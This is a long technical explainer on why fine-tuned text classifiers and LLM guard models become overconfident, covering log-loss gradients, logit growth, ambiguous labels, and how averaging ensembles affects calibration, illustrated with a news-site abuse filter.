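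Steele's results on ambiguous pairs matter more for abuse detection. Where the 100 people disagreed strongly about the label, full fine-tuning still lowered the model's loss on the majority label, while with LoRA that loss rose. Full fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to answer confidently on a training text that people disagree about.

Estienne and colleagues found that LoRA does not prevent overconfidence in larger models. *Bayesian-LoRA* compares its own method for reducing overconfidence in Llama 2 with that of *C-LoRA* (2025). Even with these methods, the expected calibration error (ECE) on six reasoning tasks ranged from 1.6 to 9.2 points.

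### Model size

Xiao and colleagues compared models of 109 to 140 million weights with larger versions of about 340 million. The larger versions had a lower ECE out-of-domain but a slightly higher one in-domain, except on commonsense reasoning, where they were better calibrated in-domain too. Xiao and colleagues recommend the larger versions, which also made fewer errors.

Larger models can be better calibrated without being less confident. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows this for prompted general models, which were not fine-tuned as classifiers and stated their confidence as part of their answers. Median confidence was between 80% and 100% at every model size. The larger models had lower ECE because their accuracy was higher and therefore closer to their confidence, which hardly changed with size.

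Overconfidence also varied by task. One model with seven billion weights needed almost no correction on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions, where its best temperature was 0.97. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are designed to mislead, its best temperature was 8.94.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on Flan-T5, using small training sets. Both methods included a few labelled examples in the prompt. Their ECE figures are hard to believe (0.945 on a two-class task with 95.6% accuracy), but their log losses are more plausible.

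On SST-2, the two-class sentiment task, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 95.2% to 95.6% but doubled the log loss, from 0.135 to 0.271. The probabilities also became more extreme, with average entropy falling from 0.056 to 0.015. On a version with five grades of sentiment, the fine-tuned model scored 47 for correct decisions, compared with 38 for the prompted model, but its log loss was 2.34, compared with 1.23. Ignoring the text and giving every grade a probability of 20% would have produced a lower log loss, 1.61, than the fine-tuned model did.

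By contrast, fine-tuning lowered the log loss on two tasks that Flan-T5 had probably not seen before, from 0.214 to 0.084 for recognizing what a user wants and from 3.94 to 2.03 for classifying political manifestos. Li and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5 had already learned SST-2 in its earlier training. If so, fine-tuning on SST-2 added little information about the task and mainly raised the model's confidence.

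Pre-training does not seem to cause the same overconfidence. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) tracked general models through pre-training. Their ECE on text prediction settled at a low level early on and stayed there while accuracy kept improving.

### Guard models

Guard models are the closest current counterpart to the news site's filter. Developers usually fine-tune them to check users' requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's responses. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on twelve datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The average ECE ranged from 14.4 points for WildGuard to 28.5 for the first Llama Guard on requests, and from 11.4 to 28.0 on responses.

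Liu and colleagues plotted the confidence of four guards on one set of requests. Three made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence and had an ECE between 19.7 and 28.6 points. The fourth guard's confidence was less extreme, and its ECE was 12.6 points.

A guard's average calibration error is a poor guide to its error on a particular kind of text. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9 points on one set of requests and 68 on another. When users were trying to get around chatbots' safety training, Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8 points on one chatbot's responses and 39.4 on another's. One likely reason for such errors is that some guards partly judge the request when they should judge only the response. When Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a blank, Llama Guard 3 gave it a 63% probability of being safe after harmless requests and 16% after harmful ones.

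Some of this miscalibration is underconfidence. On requests designed to get around safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9 points. A guard with that F1 score must be right about at least 86% of the requests, so overconfidence can account for no more than 14 of the 34.9 points. The rest must be underconfidence, if both figures describe the same predictions. Lowering the guard's confidence on every request would make the underconfidence worse.

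Newer guards have similar problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve released guards on seven datasets. Their average ECE ranged from 9.5 points for Llama Guard 3 to 25.8 for a small version of Granite Guardian. Larger guards were not always better calibrated. Qwen3Guard's ECE fell from 16.6 points in the smallest version to 13.8 in the largest, but ShieldGemma's was 19.8 with two billion weights, 11.9 with nine billion and 16.1 with 27 billion.

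Llama Guard 4 had an unremarkable ECE of 12.7 points but an average log loss of 1.69. A guard that always output a probability of 50% would have a log loss of 0.69, so Llama Guard 4 must have given some of the true labels extremely low probabilities.

These figures are hard to compare between papers. For Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 14.5 points, while Lek and colleagues report 7.7. The two teams may have worded the prompt or calculated the ECE differently. A developer who wants to know how overconfident a guard is should therefore measure it on their own texts, with the exact prompt they plan to use.

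Lek and colleagues also studied how guards reach high confidence. They showed each guard a request, adding a tenth of the text at a time. A guard's estimated probability of harm often jumped from low to nearly certain when an alarming phrase appeared, even if the whole request was harmless. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of a set of harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards' scores also vary between paraphrases of the same text, and vary more in smaller guards.

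The most extreme probabilities come from a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares it with a guard that outputs only a probability. Both were trained on the same 123,000 examples of text and images, and they detected harmful responses about equally well. The guard without reasoning had an ECE of 4.3 points. On text, its average confidence was 89.5% and its accuracy was 84.7%, so it was only mildly overconfident.

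The reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to find harmful content. The two guards started from different pre-trained models, so the reasoning may not be the only cause of these results.

The researchers also had the reasoning guard judge the same content several times, writing new reasoning each time. Its verdicts differed in 2.5% of comparisons on text and 7.8% on images. Nearly all its scores were at 0 or 1, so in most of these cases it must have given both verdicts with almost complete confidence.

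## Why training pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1

Fine-tuning lowers log loss only on the training texts, and a pre-trained language model can learn to classify nearly all of those correctly. Log loss favours correct probabilities, so where the classifier makes no mistakes, 100% confidence gives the lowest loss. The classifier then has much the same confidence on new texts, even though it gets some of them wrong.

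This is the main cause of overconfidence, but there are others. Even a simple classifier that can't memorize its training texts ends up somewhat overconfident. Many training sets also give a single label to texts that people disagree about.

### Why the loss keeps falling

Let y be 1 if a training comment's label is abusive and 0 if it is acceptable. If the filter gives the comment a logit z, and therefore a probability p, the log loss is

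L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

The direction in which training moves the logit depends on the slope of L with respect to z. The slope of the sigmoid function is p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

dL/dz = (−y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = p − y.

The slope is the probability minus the label. For an abusive comment (label 1) with a probability of 60%, the slope is −0.4, so raising the logit lowers the loss. At 98% the slope is only −0.02, but raising the logit still lowers the loss. The slope reaches zero only at a probability of 100%, which would require an infinite logit.

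The same is true of a whole training set once the filter classifies all of it correctly. Let m_i be the logit of comment i in the direction of its true class, which is z_i for an abusive comment and −z_i for an acceptable one. It is positive if the filter is right, and the comment's loss is ln(1 + e^(−m_i)). If you multiply all N logits by the same number s, the average loss and its slope are

L(s) = (1/N) Σ_i ln(1 + e^(−s m_i))

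dL/ds = −(1/N) Σ_i m_i / (1 + e^(s m_i)).

When every m_i is positive, the slope is negative for every s, so larger logits always give a lower loss. For example, if three comments have m_i values of 1, 2 and 3, their average loss is 0.163. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.049, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.006, without changing any of the filter's decisions. If the filter gets even one training comment wrong, that comment's loss grows with s, and the average loss is lowest at a finite s.

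Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, prove the matching result for more than two classes. Multiplying all logits by a number above 1 leaves the predicted class the same and never lowers its probability. They also found that the average size of an image classifier's logits kept growing during training, even on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of the classifier's ten classes. The classifier gave one of these photographs a confidence of 1.0, the same as it gave an image of a kind it had been trained on.

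### How fast the logits grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, work out the rate of growth for linear classifiers, which compute the logit by multiplying a list of input features by a list of weights. Their data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. They train with plain gradient descent, which changes the weights at each step by a fixed multiple of the slope, and they put no penalty on large weights. After t steps the weights are

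w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the weight vector with the smallest norm that puts every training example's logit on the correct side of zero, at a distance of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows far more slowly than ln t. The weights therefore grow without limit, but only as the logarithm of training time.

Suppose the classifier already gets a text right, with a logit of m in favor of the correct class. The slope of the loss is then about e^(−m) in size, so each training step raises m by an amount proportional to e^(−m), and m grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps. For the training texts closest to the boundary between the classes, ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to the logit, which multiplies the odds by ten. The training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

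The proof also covers more than two classes. It applies to the output layer of a deep network if the layers below stop changing and their outputs are separable. Fine-tuning a whole language model doesn't meet these conditions, because it changes all the layers, lasts only a few epochs and usually uses Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. In a small example, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam led to a different direction from ŵ.

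On separable data, log loss has no minimum at any finite weights, whichever optimizer is used, so larger weights can always lower it further. A developer can add weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so creates a minimum at finite weights, or stop training early.

### What growing logits do to held-out texts

Suppose the news site's filter classifies all its training comments correctly and 95% of held-out comments. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every logit has the same size z, positive or negative. The log loss on the held-out comments is

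0.95 ln(1 + e^(−z)) + 0.05 ln(1 + e^z).

| Logit size | Confidence | Log loss, training comments | Log loss, held-out comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.363 |
| 2.94 | 95.0% | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.218 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.400 |
| 14 | 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 0.700 |

Accuracy on the held-out comments is 95% in every row, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would see no change. The slope of the held-out loss with respect to the logit is the filter's confidence minus its accuracy of 0.95. The loss therefore falls while the filter is underconfident and rises once it is overconfident. It is lowest where confidence equals accuracy, at a logit of ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94.

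When the logit size grows from 4 to 8, the loss on each correctly classified comment falls by 0.018, while the loss on each mistake rises by almost 4. At a logit size of 14, the held-out loss is higher than the 0.693 the filter would get by giving every comment a probability of 50%, even though 95% of its decisions are right.

For large logits, the held-out loss is roughly the error rate times the logit size. If logits grow as ln t, so does the held-out loss. Soudry and colleagues prove this for their linear classifiers whenever ŵ misclassifies at least one held-out example. They observe the same pattern in a deep network that sorted images into ten classes, although their proof does not cover that case.

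| Epochs | Training error | Training loss | Held-out error | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes as training went on, but its held-out loss more than doubled. If nearly all of that loss came from the misclassified images, their average loss rose from about 4 to about 13. A loss of 13 means the network gave the true class a probability of about two in a million.

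Soudry and colleagues advise developers to use the held-out error rate instead of the loss to decide when to stop training. This makes sense if they only need the classifier's decisions. But a site that uses the probabilities to choose which comments go to reviewers would get a more overconfident filter and have to correct its probabilities afterwards.

Guo and colleagues saw the same divergence in 2017, in a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, test error and log loss both dropped. The loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They describe this as overfitting in the probabilities but not in the decisions.

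In the same study, deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, and increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. Both findings fit the argument about growing logits, but Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that these factors cause miscalibration.

Later image classifiers did not continue the trend toward worse calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the local filters that earlier image networks relied on. Model size and the amount of pre-training did not fully explain the difference. Low training loss makes large logits likely, but how overconfident a network becomes also depends on its architecture and how it was trained.

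### Why fine-tuning gets there quickly

A pre-trained model needs little further training to classify a small training set perfectly. The smaller BERT represents each text as 768 numbers, which pre-training has already made informative. A linear output layer with one weight per number and a constant can separate any 769 texts, whatever their labels, unless their representations happen to line up in an unusual way. Full fine-tuning also adjusts the model's other 110 million weights, so a few thousand texts constrain it little. Developers usually go through the training texts several times.

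In pre-training, the model predicts billions of words, many of them unpredictable, so it keeps making mistakes on its own training text. Very large logits would increase the loss from those mistakes. This is consistent with *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, which reports steady, low calibration error for most of pre-training. The one exception was that the error on a set of exam questions rose at the last saved version of a model, which the researchers think may be a sign of overfitting.

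*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that RoBERTa is well calibrated at predicting hidden words before any fine-tuning. According to the paper, full fine-tuning makes the model lose features that would have helped it estimate uncertainty. This could be a further cause, but good calibration on hidden words does not show that the same features would give calibrated probabilities for abuse or sentiment.

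*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explains why pre-trained language models can be calibrated. It predicts that models trained on log loss will be calibrated, after fine-tuning on example answers as well as after pre-training, if they satisfy a condition called local loss optimality. This roughly means that no simple adjustment of the model's outputs would lower its expected loss. The filter with logits of 8 fails this condition on new comments, because dividing its logits by 2.7 would halve its loss. The theory therefore does not apply to a classifier that has overfitted a small training set.

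### Confidence on right and wrong predictions

*A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) tracked the confidence of two text classifiers during fine-tuning: RoBERTa and T5, which produces its answers as text. Both models classified a text by filling in a missing word, such as "good" or "bad" after "It was". The tasks included film reviews, inference and news topics.

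They describe two phases of training. At first, accuracy and confidence both rise, and the ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. Later, accuracy levels off while confidence keeps rising, so the ECE grows. Confidence rose on wrong predictions as well as on right ones.

Adding trainable weights had a similar effect to training for longer. Chen and colleagues froze the models and inserted small trainable modules called adapters. Larger adapters made the models more confident but hardly more accurate. When they trained only a few vectors placed in front of the text, accuracy and confidence rose together and the ECE fell. Larger models also became more confident on all four tasks, but their ECE fell only where they were considerably more accurate. This suggests that extra capacity leads to overconfidence mainly once accuracy has little room to improve.

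For the final comparison of methods, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on three tasks, one of which used Civil Comments, the collection of news-site comments.

| Task | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 85.9% | 96.2% | 97.6% | 87.4% |
| Amazon reviews (three classes) | 90.9% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 90.8% |
| Civil Comments | 86.9% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 92.9% |

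A filter that assigns 87% confidence to every prediction and is right 87% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though it is 87% confident in every mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in treating high confidence on wrong predictions as miscalibration in itself. The difference between average confidence and accuracy in the table is stronger evidence of miscalibration. On Civil Comments it is 11 percentage points, out of a possible 13 at that accuracy.

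Confidence is also high on inputs unrelated to the task. After fine-tuning on film reviews, RoBERTa had an average confidence of 98.3% on test reviews, 94.9% on sentences from novels and 96.3% on strings of 20 random words. A random string has no sentiment, so nothing in it justifies such high confidence. The large weights produced by training apply to every input, as they did to the house numbers in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

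How far a classifier moves into the second phase depends on the training setup. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) fine-tuned BERT with log loss on the same Quora question pairs that Desai and Durrett used. Accuracy was similar, but the ECE was 5.8 points, about twice Desai and Durrett's figure. Longer or faster training could explain the higher ECE, although the two teams may also have measured it differently.

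### Overconfidence without memorization

A classifier can be overconfident even if it has far too few weights to memorize its training texts. Bai, Mei and colleagues prove this for logistic regression in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the input features and applies the sigmoid function. A developer who freezes BERT and trains only a new output layer is doing logistic regression on the 768 numbers BERT produces for each text.

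The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The features are independent and follow the standard normal distribution.
- The labels really do come from a logistic model with some true set of weights, so the classifier has the correct form.
- Training finds the weights with the lowest log loss on the training data and puts no penalty on large weights.
- The number of examples n and the number of weights d both grow toward infinity, while the ratio d/n approaches a fixed, small value.

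Under these conditions, the classifier is overconfident at every stated probability p between 50% and 100%:

p − P(Y = 1 | stated probability = p) ≈ C_p × d/n, with C_p > 0.

Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly halves the overconfidence but never makes it disappear.

Training pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1 because the fitted weights are the true weights plus estimation error. The error makes the weight vector longer on average, so the logits tend to be too far from zero. It also adds noise to every logit that is unrelated to the label. Suppose the classifier gives a logit of 3, or a probability of 95.3%. Among all examples with that logit, the true logits might average 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A logit of 2.4 corresponds to 91.7%, but the average true probability is about 90.9%, because the sigmoid flattens out above zero and examples with true logits below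 2.4 lower the average by more than those above it raise it.

Bai and colleagues use true weights of length 1 in their simulations. For weights of that length, the approximation gives an overconfidence of about one percentage point at a stated probability of 90% with 100 examples per weight, and about six points with 20. The simulations used 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The classifier was overconfident at every ratio of examples to features they tried, by an amount that closely matched the theory.

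Classical statistics gives a different answer because it keeps the number of weights fixed while the number of examples grows. In that case, the model is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident at any stated probability. Bai and colleagues argue that a fixed ratio of weights to examples is closer to how people use these models.

Overconfidence is not inevitable. The classifier was underconfident when a specially designed curve replaced the sigmoid, though only for probabilities between 50% and 51%. Penalizing large weights also generally reduces overconfidence.

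The evidence outside the theorem's assumptions is experimental. Bai and colleagues ran logistic regression on 25,000 images with 3,072 features each, sorted into five classes, and the classifier was again overconfident. It was even more overconfident when they replaced the real labels with labels sampled from a fitted logistic model, which guarantees that the classifier has the correct form for the data.

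To have 100 comments per weight, the news site would need to label 76,800 comments to train the output layer of a frozen BERT. With 15,360 comments, it would have 20 per weight. BERT's features are neither independent nor normally distributed, so the estimates of one and six points are only rough. The theorem doesn't cover full fine-tuning, where the weights far outnumber the texts.

### Ambiguous texts with a single label

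If seven out of ten people would call a comment abusive, you might want the filter to give it 70%. Whether training with log loss produces that result depends on how the comments were labelled. Suppose the training set contains many nearly identical comments, each labelled by one randomly chosen person. About 70% of them are labelled abusive, so the average slope of the loss at a predicted probability p is p − 0.7, which is zero at 70%. But most comments appear only once, with one label, and a model flexible enough to tell them apart can fit each label separately. The slope for each comment is then zero only at 0% or 100%.

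Majority voting changes what a classifier is trained to predict, because the labels no longer record the size of the majority. Chen and colleagues' version of Civil Comments, for example, labels a comment toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5. The table shows the calibrated probability of an abusive label under three ways of labelling.

| People who would call the comment abusive | Label from one random person | Majority of five random people | Majority of everyone |
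|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

A filter that predicts the majority label should therefore be more extreme than the opinions behind it.

To find out how much people disagree, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 examples from three existing test sets. From SNLI and MNLI, which are inference tests, they chose examples on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. They relabelled all of the third set, in which the task is to choose which of two events better explains how a story turned out.

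One example describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. Raters judged whether this implies that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Three of the five original raters said yes, so the official label was "entailment". Of the 100 new raters, 50 said yes and 50 said the description neither implies nor contradicts the statement. Fine-tuning on the official label would push the classifier's probability for entailment toward 100%.

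In other cases the old label did not match the majority opinion of the new raters. Three of five raters had said that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters said that this does not follow. The majority label changed for 25% of the chosen SNLI examples and 32% of those from MNLI, or about 4% and 5% of the full test sets. The full-set figures are minimums because Nie and colleagues did not relabel the examples on which the original raters had mostly agreed.

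Some of the disagreement could come from carelessness. To limit this, Nie and colleagues mixed in examples with an almost unanimous answer and blocked raters who got too many of them wrong. The remaining raters answered about 92% of these examples correctly, so a few stray votes out of 100 mean little, but carelessness can't easily explain an even split.

The language models tested were almost always right on examples where raters agreed, but barely better than guessing where raters were most divided. Their probabilities also did not match the split in the raters' votes. A classifier that is equally confident on clear and divided examples will therefore be most overconfident on the divided ones.

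Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, use ChaosNLI to show that the usual calibration measures penalize a classifier for reporting disagreement among raters. They imagine an oracle that outputs the exact share of raters who chose each label. Its top choice always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. Its average confidence is 75% because raters disagree, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 25 points. RoBERTa was less accurate on the same examples, at 74%, but had a lower ECE of 14 points.

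As an alternative, they compare the classifier's probabilities with the raters' votes on each text separately. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between probability and vote share over all classes. If the raters split 50–50 and the classifier gives 95% and 5%, the difference is 45 points. The oracle scores zero, and RoBERTa averaged 26 points. Fitting a temperature cut RoBERTa's ECE from 14 points to 3 but lowered this average only to 22. Vote shares estimated from just 20 of the 100 raters were much closer to the full vote than RoBERTa's probabilities were.

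Baan and colleagues show that when people disagree, a classifier can't be calibrated for both the majority label and the share of people who choose each label. The title of their paper overstates this result. The oracle is underconfident as a forecast of the majority label, since it is right every time but states 75% on average, and ECE measures that forecast correctly.

The choice between these two targets determines what a probability near 50% means. If the filter predicts the majority verdict of a large panel, 50% means the verdict is uncertain, perhaps because the comment uses slang that was not in the training data. A reviewer who knows the slang can settle it. If the filter predicts the share of people who would object, 50% can be correct, because half of them would. Another reviewer adds only one more opinion, and the site needs a rule for comments that divide its readers.

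## What averaging does to probabilities

Suppose the news site trains its filter five times, changing only the seed, and averages the five probabilities for each comment. If all five runs put a comment in the same class, the averaged probability is exactly as confident as the runs are on average. If they disagree about the class, it is less confident.

### Why confidence cannot rise

Let p_m(k) be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let E be the class with the highest average probability, which is the one the ensemble picks. With M members,

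ensemble's confidence = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(E) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m max_k p_m(k) = members' mean confidence.

An ensemble's confidence in its pick, E, is at most the average of its members' confidences in their own picks, because no member gives E a higher probability than it gives its own pick. The two are equal when every member picks E. With two classes, a member that picks the other class with confidence c gives E a probability of 1 − c, which lowers the ensemble's confidence by (2c − 1)/M relative to that average, where M is the number of members. Wu and Gales (2021) build their analysis of ensembles on this inequality in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*

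The table shows this for two comments.

| | First comment | Second comment |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities of abuse | 99%, 98%, 97%, 99%, 95% | 99%, 99%, 98%, 3%, 97% |
| Members' mean confidence | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Ensemble's probability of abuse | 97.6% | 79.2% |
| Variance of the members' probabilities | 0.0002 | 0.145 |
| Members' mean entropy | 0.109 | 0.096 |
| Ensemble's entropy | 0.113 | 0.511 |

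On comments like the first, the ensemble makes the same decisions as its members, with the same average confidence, so if the members are overconfident by six points, the ensemble is too. The second comment moves into the news site's review band because one run puts it in the other class.

When all the members of an ensemble are nearly certain, averaging their probabilities is much like counting votes. With five such members, the average for the class most of them favour can only be near 100%, 80% or 60%, and the ensemble is 80% confident in a mistake only when four of the five are wrong.

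### How much averaging lowers overconfidence

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measure the effect with a score they call deviation from calibration. For two classes, with y equal to 1 for an abusive comment and 0 for an acceptable one, it is

DC = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)].

The first term is the Brier score. The second is the Brier score the classifier would expect if its own probabilities were correct. A positive difference means overconfidence, a negative one means underconfidence, and a calibrated classifier scores zero. You can also write the score in terms of the confidence c and a number a that is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong:

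DC = E[(2c − 1)(c − a)].

This score is the gap between confidence and accuracy, with more weight on predictions further from 50%. The filter that was 93% accurate on 900 comments at 99% confidence and 65% accurate on 100 comments at 70% confidence has a score of 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.055. Like the signed gap, the score can be zero for a classifier that is not calibrated.

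For an ensemble that averages probabilities with equal weights, Rahaman and Thiery's identity is

DC(ensemble) = members' mean DC − 2V,

where V is the variance of the members' probabilities for one text, averaged over all texts. The proof takes two steps. If the members' probabilities for a text have mean p̄ and variance v, the average of their squares is p̄² + v. The squared error of p̄ is therefore lower than the members' mean squared error by v, and p̄(1 − p̄) is higher than the members' mean value of p(1 − p) by v. Subtracting the second change from the first lowers the score by 2v.

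For the first comment in the table, that is a fall of 0.0004. For the second, it is 0.29.

Half of the fall is a real improvement in the Brier score, and the other half comes from less extreme probabilities. The improvement does not depend on the label. For the second comment, it is 0.145 either way. If the comment is abusive, the members' mean squared error is 0.188 and the ensemble's is 0.043. If it is acceptable, the figures are 0.772 and 0.627. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) relies on the same equality in forecasts of El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific. It measures disagreement by the variance between runs that differ only in their seeds, which can be calculated before anyone knows the outcome.

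The improvement is relative to the average member, not the best one. If the second comment is acceptable, the run that gave it 3% was nearly perfect, and averaging replaced its prediction with a worse one.

Entropy rises for a similar reason. Krüger (2024) shows in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that the entropy of an averaged prediction equals the members' mean entropy plus a term for their disagreement. For the second comment, the members' mean entropy is 0.096, and disagreement adds the other 0.415.

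The identity also gives a rough test of whether averaging will be enough. If the members are nearly certain, the squared difference between two of their probabilities is close to 1 when they pick different classes and close to 0 when they pick the same one. Averaging then lowers the score by about (1 − 1/M) times the share of texts on which two members disagree. If five filters each score 0.055, two of them would need to disagree on about 7% of comments, on average, for the averaged probabilities to score zero. If they disagree on only 1%, the score falls by 0.008 and most of the overconfidence remains. Bui and colleagues found disagreement of almost 20% on one difficult task, but the rate varies widely between tasks and models.

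### How far logits must spread

The same calculation is possible for logits. Suppose a very large number of runs give one comment logits that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of their probabilities has no simple exact formula, but there is a standard approximation:

average probability ≈ sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)).

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) sets out the derivation. The sigmoid nearly matches the cumulative normal curve once you stretch that curve so that both have the same slope at zero. The average of a cumulative normal curve over normally distributed inputs does have an exact formula, and converting it back to a sigmoid gives the expression above.

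With a mean logit of 5, a single typical run gives 99.3%.

| Standard deviation of the logits | Runs with a negative logit | Number that divides the mean logit | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1.18 | 98.6% |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 1.86 | 93.6% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 2.13 | 91.3% |
| 20 | 40% | 12.6 | 59.8% |

The approximation is slightly too low here. *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (Holmes, Arps and Reale, 2026) gives nearly exact values of 98.9% for a standard deviation of 1 and 94.8% for 2.5.

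The average stays above 90% even with a standard deviation of 3, where the runs' probabilities commonly range from 88% to 99.97%. It falls to 60% only when the standard deviation is near 20. At that point the average is again a count of votes, because almost every run is certain and 60% of them call the comment abusive.

The divisor in the third column works like the temperature in temperature scaling. Desai and Durrett's BERT needed a temperature of 1.34 on the Quora questions and 2.91 on the tweets. For averaging to have the same effect, the standard deviation of a typical text's logit between runs would have to be about 1.4 on the questions and 4.4 on the tweets. Averaging has one advantage over a single temperature because its divisor is larger for texts on which the runs vary more, so it can lower the confidence on a disputed comment and leave a clear one nearly unchanged.

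### Averaging logits instead

Some developers average the members' logits and convert the result to a probability. If two members have logits of 6 and −2, their probabilities are 99.8% and 11.9%, which average to 56%. The average of their logits is 2, which converts to a probability of 88%.

The results differ because the size of a logit matters much more when averaging logits than when averaging probabilities. Replacing the 6 with a 12 would raise the average probability by about a tenth of a percentage point, but it would raise the average logit from 2 to 5. For the comment that got 3% from one run and at least 97% from the others, averaging logits gives 93% instead of 79%. If the logits are spread symmetrically around 5, their average is 5, so the ensemble gives 99.3% however much the runs disagree.

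When all members pick the same class in a two-class task, averaging logits is at least as confident as averaging probabilities, which makes it a poor choice for reducing overconfidence. When they pick different classes, either method can be more confident. If logits are averaged, one extreme member can outweigh several moderate ones. For example, if four filters have a logit of 3 and a fifth has a logit of −20, the average probability of abuse is 76%, but the average logit is −1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 17%.

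Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, treat averaging probabilities and averaging logits as the two ends of a range of generalised means. Averaging probabilities uses the arithmetic mean, and averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. They prove that for every text, every method in this range, including both ends, has a log loss no higher than the members' mean log loss. There is no such guarantee outside the range. The theorem does not establish which method within the range gives the best probabilities.

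Averaging logits can still improve accuracy. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) tested ensembles of two to eight models, some trained on sound and others on images. Averaging logits had the highest accuracy at every size, and averaging uncorrected probabilities had the lowest. Models that use different kinds of input may differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, so this result may not apply to runs of one text classifier that differ only in their random seeds.

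### What more members cannot remove

For a fixed set of training comments, runs with independently chosen seeds vary independently, so the variance of the average of M runs is the seed variance divided by M. For the earlier comment, whose probability had a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, the standard deviation would still be about 11 points between averages of five runs and about 8 points between averages of ten.

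As an ensemble grows, its average prediction approaches the mean prediction of all possible runs, which can itself be wrong. If that mean is 97% for a group of comments of which 80% are abusive, an ensemble of 1,000 runs will be overconfident by about 17 percentage points. The runs can share this error because they all start from the same pre-trained model and learn from the same comments, which lack some slang and include some wrong labels. Log loss also favours larger logits in every run.

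A formula from 1996 by Ueda and Nakano separates these parts. In the form that *DICE* (2021) gives, the expected squared difference between the average p̄ and its target t is

E[(p̄ − t)²] = bias² + v/M + (1 − 1/M) × cov.

The bias is the difference between the members' expected prediction and the target, v is the members' average variance, and cov is the average covariance between two members. The expectation here covers new training sets as well as new seeds. Two members trained on the same comments then have a positive covariance, because an unusual training set moves both in the same direction. If all members have the same variance and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

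v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

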